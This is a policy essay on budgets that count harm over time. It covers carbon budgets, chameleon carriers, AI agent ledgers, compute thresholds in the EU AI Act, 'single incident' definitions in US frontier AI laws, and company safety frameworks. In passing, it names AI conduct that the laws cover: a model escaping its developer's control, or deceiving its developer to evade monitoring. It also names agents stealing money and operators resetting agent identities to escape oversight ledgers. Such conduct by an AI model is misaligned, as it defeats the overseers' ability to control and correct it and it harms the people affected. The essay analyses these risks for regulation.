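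The first large surplus came in 2013–2017, when emissions were 384 million tonnes below the cap. The committee advised against carrying any of it forward, because most of it came from accounting changes and the lasting effects of the recession, and very little from climate policy. In 2019, the government decided to carry forward 88 million tonnes to protect against technical changes in how the country counts its emissions. It did not end up needing them, because emissions in 2018–2022 were 391 million tonnes below the next cap even without the 88.

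In 2024, the committee again advised against carrying the surplus forward. Part of the surplus existed because the pandemic had kept people at home. Moving all 391 million tonnes into 2023–2027 would raise that period's budget of 1,950 million tonnes by a fifth.

Carrying unused allowance forward does not increase the sum of the caps. If one period's cap is 100 and the next is 80, a country that emits 70 and then 110 has emitted 180, which is what the two caps allow together. When a harm depends on the total, as warming does, carrying allowance forward looks harmless and gives governments a reason to cut emissions early. A lifetime budget gives agents the same reason to hold back early.

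The argument holds only if the original total was right. Parliament set the cap for 2023–2027 in 2011, when the UK's long-term goal was to cut emissions by 80% by 2050. The goal is now net zero, so the original caps add up to more than the country now wants to emit. A surplus from a loose cap or a recession is mostly evidence that the cap was too high. The UK's 2019 decision suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a government keeps a small reserve for a stated purpose and cancels the rest.

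### Revised estimates of the budget

Sometimes the budget grows because scientists change their estimate of it. In 2017, Richard Millar and colleagues estimated in *Nature Geoscience* that people could emit about 730 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide after 2015 and still have roughly a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Earlier figures from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, implied about 240 billion.

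Some newspapers reported that climate scientists had exaggerated the danger, which Millar and colleagues denied. Part of the increase came from a real improvement, which was to start from observed temperatures. The climate models behind the earlier figures had simulated more past warming than had occurred. But critics noted that the result depended heavily on the choice of temperature record. Millar and colleagues put warming so far at about 0.9 °C, using a record with gaps in the Arctic, where warming is fastest. Raising the estimate of past warming by 0.1 °C removes roughly 220 billion tonnes from the remaining budget.

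In 2018 the IPCC adopted a similar approach, which raised its estimate by about 300 billion tonnes. Later revisions lowered the estimate. The IPCC put the budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Three years later, Forster and colleagues put it at 250 billion. People had emitted only about 120 billion tonnes in between, so re-estimation accounted for about half of the drop.

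This history looks like honest correction. The temperature limit did not change, the researchers published their methods for others to criticize, and the revisions have both raised and lowered the budget. At JPMorgan, by contrast, the change came during a breach, from the office that had caused it, and moved the measure in the direction that office needed.

A government can misuse even honest revisions to a budget. If it uses every increase immediately but waits for more research after every decrease, it will overshoot even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the best estimate of a budget is 800 units, and each year it is equally likely to rise or fall by 50. If the government accepts only the increases, the limit rises by an average of 25 units a year and reaches 1,000 after about eight years, although the underlying danger has not changed.

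### A new identity

The most complete way to reset a budget is to take on a new identity. In June 2008, US regulators ordered a Texas bus company, Angel Tours, to stop operating because of safety violations. Its owner was soon running buses under the name Iguala BusMex. In August, one of them crashed in Sherman, Texas, and 17 people died.

Regulators call such firms chameleon carriers. For a 2012 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared new applications with the records of existing companies. It identified 1,136 applicants in 2010 with signs of being chameleons, such as a shared address or phone number combined with a motive to escape an old record, up from 759 in 2005. Of the suspected chameleons, 18% later had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. A match does not prove evasion, but the difference suggests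 that the old record still predicted danger after the name changed.

Since 2012, the regulator has been able to merge the records of two companies if one is a continuation of the other, so that the new company carries the old one's record. To decide whether it is a continuation, the regulator looks at whether the two share owners, managers, vehicles, staff or premises.

Creating fake websites is a cheaper form of the trick, because each new domain name costs only a few dollars and brings its own privacy budget. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a proposal to make sites register with a trusted authority before they receive a budget. Some companies resisted because registration would make the system less open. The draft standard instead relies on a shared budget for all sites, set far above any single site's so that it doesn't restrict normal browsing.

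AI agents can change identity even more easily. An operator can restart an agent, replace its model with a newer version, or move it to a subsidiary, and a ledger tied to the agent's name or version would restart at zero. Recording every charge against the operator as well closes most of these gaps, but it does not help if the operator dissolves and its owners start another company with the same agents, customers and staff. Preventing that requires a regulator with powers like those regulators have over bus companies, because a ledger inside the first company cannot bind the second.

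### Rules for resets and what they cost

The person who approves a reset should not depend on the work that the reset allows. Even that may not be enough, since JPMorgan's chief risk officer approved the bank's higher limit. A stronger rule also caps the total that approvals can ever restore. If the budget is 800 units and all approvals together may add at most 100, lasting loss stays at 900 or below. The drawback is that even an excellent reason to restore more than 100 units has to wait for people who can change the cap. Changing it should take more time and evidence than an ordinary approval.

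Charges should also persist after whoever incurred them is replaced. When the operator installs a new version of an agent, the old version's charges stay in the account, along with any unused budget. If the old version caused 700 units of loss through a fault that engineers have since fixed, the new one begins with only 100 units, because the 700 units of damage still exist. This can seem unfair, and it may discourage a company from buying a troubled competitor and running its agents better. The right way to reward a safer version is to lower the charge for each future action once tests justify it, which makes the remaining 100 units last longer.

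When the operator changes a measure, it should run the old and new versions together and apply the stricter result. If JPMorgan had done this in January 2012, the old model would have kept showing a breach while staff looked for errors in the new one. The trial has to last long enough for real losses to appear, which could take months. Meanwhile, the operator has to run two sets of calculations, and if the old measure is too strict, it will keep blocking useful work. The operator should also set the comparison date in advance, and apply a result that raises charges as promptly as one that lowers them.

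Designers can combine a short ledger that resets often with a slower one. Suppose a 30-day window limits bursts of harm, while a long-run ledger of 800 units regains budget only when staff confirm a repair. The agents cause 10 units of harm a day, of which staff can repair 8, and each repair takes 20 days. About 160 units are therefore awaiting repair at any moment, and 2 units a day are permanent. The long-run ledger lasts about 320 days, four times as long as one that never regains budget, and unrepaired harm never exceeds 800 units.

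The drawback is that staff have to confirm repairs. They can check a bank statement to see that a refund arrived, but it is much harder to confirm that a customer's trust has returned or that nobody kept a copy of a leaked file. Harm that staff can't confirm as repaired has to stay in the ledger. If they can confirm only half of the repairs in this example, the ledger stops the agents after about 120 days, even though the real damage is no greater than before.

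## Whether AI rules count totals or single events

A company that adopts such rules for itself can also drop them, so it matters what the law requires. AI laws in the EU and three US states use a running total, but it measures the computing power used to train a model. The state laws apply to harm from single incidents. The EU's rules come closer to using a total for harm, but they don't set one.

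### Totals of computing power

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", such as assessing that risk and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model belongs in this class when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count them. For many large language models, a rough formula is enough:

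training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, shows that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same threshold and nearly the same wording.

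#### What belongs in the sum

As a general rule, the Commission wants companies to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then lists some exceptions.

| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model, including later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private training data, including samples the company throws away | Generating training data that anyone can access |
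| Training other models whose parameters the company merges into this one | Training a parent model whose outputs teach this one, a method called distillation |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

The company's estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a reported 0.8 × 10²⁵ could actually be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

The total covers a model's whole life, so a new version does not restart the count. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the sum is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. This rule handles resets better than most ledgers for AI agents do.

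The count works less well when a model passes from one company to another. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and four companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵. Together they add 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than the original training used, but none exceeds the one-third limit.

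The Commission set the rule because it thinks most small changes don't alter a model's risk enough to justify a new set of duties. It calls the one-third mark indicative and expects few modifications to reach it at present. California has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer itself has used, which seems to leave out a company that only fine-tunes another company's model.

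Distillation leaves a second gap. A company could use a large model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, to teach a smaller one. If training the smaller model and producing its data took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, only those would count toward the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

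#### Why this is not a total of harm

Training compute is a total of inputs, and it mostly stops growing when a company finishes training, about when the model starts to affect the world. A model that ten researchers use has the same total as an identical model running inside ten million agents. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and capabilities are at least as imperfect a proxy for harm.

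Also, a company that passes the threshold takes on duties but can still proceed, which a budget would not allow. The figure is popular because a company can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can roughly check it. EPA preferred hours of operation to tons of pollution for the same reason.

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated, even as a way to pick out the most capable models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code wrote, in a statement on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute within a few years. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027.

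### Harm from a single incident

SB 53 does put a number on harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. But the harm must be "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and the list that follows has three entries:

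1. Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Escaping the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, and adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Illinois's SB 315 follows them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the signed version as virtually identical on this point, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also quotes the words "single incident". The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

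Suppose one unit in the running example is $1 million, so agents steal $10 million a day. The total passes $1 billion on day 101. Whether this legally counts as a catastrophe depends on what connects the thefts, because the definitions do not specify where one incident ends and the next begins. The table compares four ways to lose $1.01 billion.

| How the loss happens | Is it a single incident? |
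|---|---|
| One cyberattack empties a financial exchange in a day | Yes |
| One agent steals $10 million a day for 101 days through the same flaw | Arguable |
| Agents at 101 unconnected companies each steal $10 million | Almost certainly not |
| An assistant's bad financial advice costs 1.01 million people $1,000 each | No, and bad advice is not on the list of conduct either |

An earlier draft of the Californian bill would have covered the second case. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with more than 50 in the final law. A 101-day theft is clearly a course of conduct. The draft probably would not have covered the third and fourth cases.

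#### Which incidents developers must report

Developers must also report some incidents that fall below the catastrophic threshold. Only one of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" depends on that threshold. The other three are theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures one person is therefore reportable, but a $10 million theft with no injury and no such deception is not, even if 101 such thefts add up to $1.01 billion.

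Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires anyone to add up the reports and compare the total with a limit. The nearest thing to a running total is a yearly public summary of the incidents officials have reviewed, which California starts in 2027 and New York in 2028. The summary can show a trend in reported incidents, but it leaves out losses too small to report.

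#### The case for counting single incidents

Legislators have good reason to keep the words "single incident", which limit the definition to unusual cases. A product that costs each of its billion users one dollar causes $1 billion of damage. Without those words, almost every large developer would eventually pass the threshold for some kind of unsupervised misconduct.

Sudden harm also differs from slow harm of the same size, because sixty people who arrive at a hospital in an hour may overwhelm it even if it could treat them over a year. California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that legislators had sudden harm in mind. Victims of scattered harm can also turn to ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection.

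These arguments justify a separate rule for sudden disasters, but they do not show that other laws will address slow ones. A lawsuit over a $1,000 loss from bad advice is rarely worth bringing. And a court that compensates each victim has no reason to ask how close the total harm is to a level from which society could not recover.

### What the EU's code of practice adds up

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company must decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable. A model with four individually acceptable risks could therefore still fail the overall test. The code has no test based on a single incident. The company must add a safety margin, and it may not release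 the model if it finds any individual risk or the overall risk unacceptable.

The code also requires a model's versions to be assessed together. A company may offer one version for coding, another with extra tools and a third with fewer safeguards. In assessing risk, the word "model" covers all the versions that "in aggregate" create the risk, so a company cannot divide a risk into harmless-looking pieces by releasing more versions.

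The code accounts for slow harm more fully than the state laws in other ways too. Its examples of risks that companies should consider include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power, all of which can worsen gradually. An appendix lists features that make a risk more serious, such as compounding or being hard to reverse. Reports on serious incidents must give start and end dates and any related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses.

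But the code gives no method for calculating the overall risk, and a company may express its estimates in words such as "moderate", which can't be added together. The total also covers only one model at a time. If a company has ten models that each carry an acceptable risk, no provision clearly requires it to consider whether their combined risk is acceptable, and none adds up the risks of different companies' models.

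Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes draft EU guidelines that also judge combinations, in this case for AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment. A system can escape the strict rules if it performs only a narrow task, but an agent made of several parts can't use this exception merely because each part would qualify. Regulators will look at the agent as a whole, though this test combines its components without adding anything up over time.

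The duties on general-purpose models survived the EU's July 2026 amendments, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. The code remains weaker than a formal technical standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, notes that only a standard gives a company a legal presumption that it complies, and that the Commission has not yet requested one for these models.

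### Company safety frameworks

Leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks. Most set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon, and list the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. In the versions described here, none of the frameworks from the three largest US developers caps total risk across all the company's models or over time.

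OpenAI's April 2025 framework nearly excludes slow harm. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the possible harm meets five conditions, one of which is that the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". Permanent losses that build up slowly could still qualify as irremediable, but slow harm that people could in principle repair would not qualify, even if repair always lags behind the damage. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way and left it to its other policies.

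Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with the model. A test based on this threshold has to cover more than one reply, but it still measures what a model can do rather than how much manipulation it has carried out.

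Anthropic's October 2024 framework included a running count of capability rather than harm. The company promised a full new assessment when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) reached four times that of the last fully assessed model, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the fourth would bring the total to about 5.1 times the original and trigger an assessment, whereas comparing each model only with the previous release would never reach the fourfold threshold.

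In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promised regular reports on the overall level of risk from its models. This is the closest any of the three has come to keeping a running total, but the reports themselves do not limit that total.

A company could add a cumulative budget to its framework, and US state law would then give it some force. In New York, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to leave a budget out. A company that included one could still raise it later, since the New York and Californian laws only require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

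### The marginal-risk test

Developers and regulators often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors set out this test in 2024 for models that anyone can download. If a model explains how to make a poison, its marginal risk depends on how much easier the poison is to make with the model than with a search engine, a library and the models already available.

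The EU's code applies a strong form of the test. It exempts a model from its cybersecurity commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding a model closely achieves little if a thief could freely download a better one.

#### The baseline that moves

The objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 0.1%, and a release passes if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 30 passing releases, the chance can be 3.1%. In 1995, Daniel Pauly described this kind of error in fisheries science as a "shifting baseline". Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so failed to notice the long decline.

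The AI Act's definition of systemic risk can shift in the same way. It covers only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not regard this level as fixed. A model that reached the level in 2025 may fall below it by 2028, even though it can do the same damage as before. The definition does not depend on whether society has better defences by then.

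The arithmetic shows where the mistake lies. Let R₀ be the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after release number n. Then

R₃₀ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₃₀ − R₂₉)

The marginal risks add up exactly to the total increase, so a moving baseline is a good way to set how much each release counts against a cumulative budget. But developers compare each release's marginal risk with a per-action cap, and nobody keeps a running total.

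Adding up the risk from each release gives the wrong total if developers compare themselves with what others are about to release. Suppose two companies plan equally capable models, and the yearly risk rises by 2 percentage points whether one of them releases or both do. Each can correctly argue that its release adds nothing, given the other's. The two increases then add up to zero, although the risk has risen by 2 points.

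Company policies allow this reasoning. Anthropic's 2024 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, which requires that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

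#### The defence

The marginal test suits a developer deciding whether to release a model. Blocking a release that adds no risk prevents no harm, and it denies people the benefits, which may include better defences against attacks. A test of absolute risk would hold the thirtieth developer responsible for what the first 29 did. And if only the careful companies stop, the least careful ones determine how fast development goes. Anthropic gave roughly this reason in 2026 for no longer promising to pause on its own.

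This is a strong defence of the test as a guide for one company, but a weaker one for a government, which can restrain all 30 releases at once. A fixed baseline is a possible compromise. OpenAI's framework tracks only harms that people could not have caused with the tools available at a fixed date, such as 2021, so a danger stays on the list even if a competitor's 2025 model also poses it. However, the fixed date only determines which dangers OpenAI tracks and does not limit how much risk the company may add.

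### Cumulative effects in environmental review

US environmental law once had a definition that covered this problem almost exactly. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In regulations issued in 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to include a project's cumulative impact, meaning its effect when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carried them out. Such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

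Suppose ten roads each destroy 2 hectares of a 40-hectare wetland. Reviewed alone, the tenth road removes 5% of the original area. Under the 1978 definition, the agency reviewing that road had to include the 18 hectares already lost and report that half of the wetland would be gone. It did not have to determine who was responsible for the earlier losses.

The definition required agencies to study the total but not to limit it, so an agency could accurately describe the loss of half a wetland and still approve the road. Critics also complained that agencies wrote long, speculative accounts of other people's projects, which delayed decisions and gave opponents more to challenge in court.

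The rule then changed three times in five years. In 2020, the first Trump administration deleted the definition, arguing that agencies should focus on effects with a close causal link to the project. The Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the council withdrew all its regulations under the act, effective that April, and it finalized the withdrawal in January 2026. In its guidance, the council notes that the act refers to reasonably foreseeable effects and never uses the term "cumulative effects".

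The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in May 2025, when it held that an agency reviewing a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah did not have to study the effects of separate oil wells and refineries at either end of the line. Federal agencies now follow their own procedures and may still consider combined effects, but no government-wide regulation defines cumulative impact or requires agencies to study it.

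California's environmental law still requires reviews to consider cumulative effects, in words close to those of the 1978 federal rules. The review of a new data centre in the state may therefore have to cover its combined effect with other projects, but California's law on the AI models that run inside it counts harm by single incident.

The federal definition lasted for 42 years, but an administration could remove it without Congress because it was in a regulation. A lifetime budget for AI harm would need to outlast several governments to be effective, so putting it in a regulation would be risky.

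### Could a binding budget for AI harm work?

A binding budget would close the gap shown in the table of four losses, because it would cover the 101 unconnected thefts. Someone would have to decide in advance how much theft by AI agents is too much. The objections are about how to measure the harm, how to divide it among companies and who would keep the running total.

Measurement is the hardest part of a cumulative budget. In 1990, Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from US power plants and required monitors in the chimneys to measure them continuously. Nobody has a comparable monitor for lost trust or weakened skills. Stolen money, leaked records and physical injuries are much easier to count, because banks, companies and hospitals already record them. A first budget could be limited to those harms, but it would miss much of what worries Kasirzadeh and might push companies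 towards harms that nobody counts.

A fixed budget for total harm also penalises an assistant for gaining users. If a safer assistant halves the harm per user but ends up with four times as many users, its total harm doubles. This is another reason to reserve fixed totals for permanent losses.

Dividing the harm among companies is difficult, but a single account for the whole industry makes it unnecessary. Suppose criminals steal $30 million using one company's model to write messages, a second company's model to imitate voices and a third company's platform to run the agents. Attributing the full amount to each company produces a total of $90 million. If only marginal contributions count, the total may be zero, since each company can say that a rival's product would have worked as well. An industry-wide account records the $30 million once, just as the 1978 definition counted everyone's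 roads.

Regulators would then need shares only to decide who has to stop when the account runs low. Without shares, one careless company could use up the account and force the rest to stop, much as a runaway workflow can stop other workflows within a single company. Quotas would help here too, but large companies would want quotas in proportion to their size, and new companies would have no history to support a claim.

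A cumulative budget also needs someone who can see everything that counts against it. An operator sees everything its own agents do, but it has an incentive to report low numbers. A developer can monitor its model across many customers, but not copies that people have downloaded. Governments could collect figures from everyone, but three US states with separate reporting systems may each receive a report on the same incident, and adding their totals would count it three times.

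The European Commission is probably the best placed at the moment to track and limit cumulative harm. Companies that follow the code send it reports on serious incidents, including serious harm to health or property, with no $1 billion minimum. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

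But those reports arrive after the harm. A company has between 2 and 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of incident, and its final report can come 60 days after the incident is resolved. At $10 million a day, a 15-day delay lets through another $150 million. A regulator tallying these reports could therefore limit how many agents may operate next quarter, but only the operator's own software can block the next payment.
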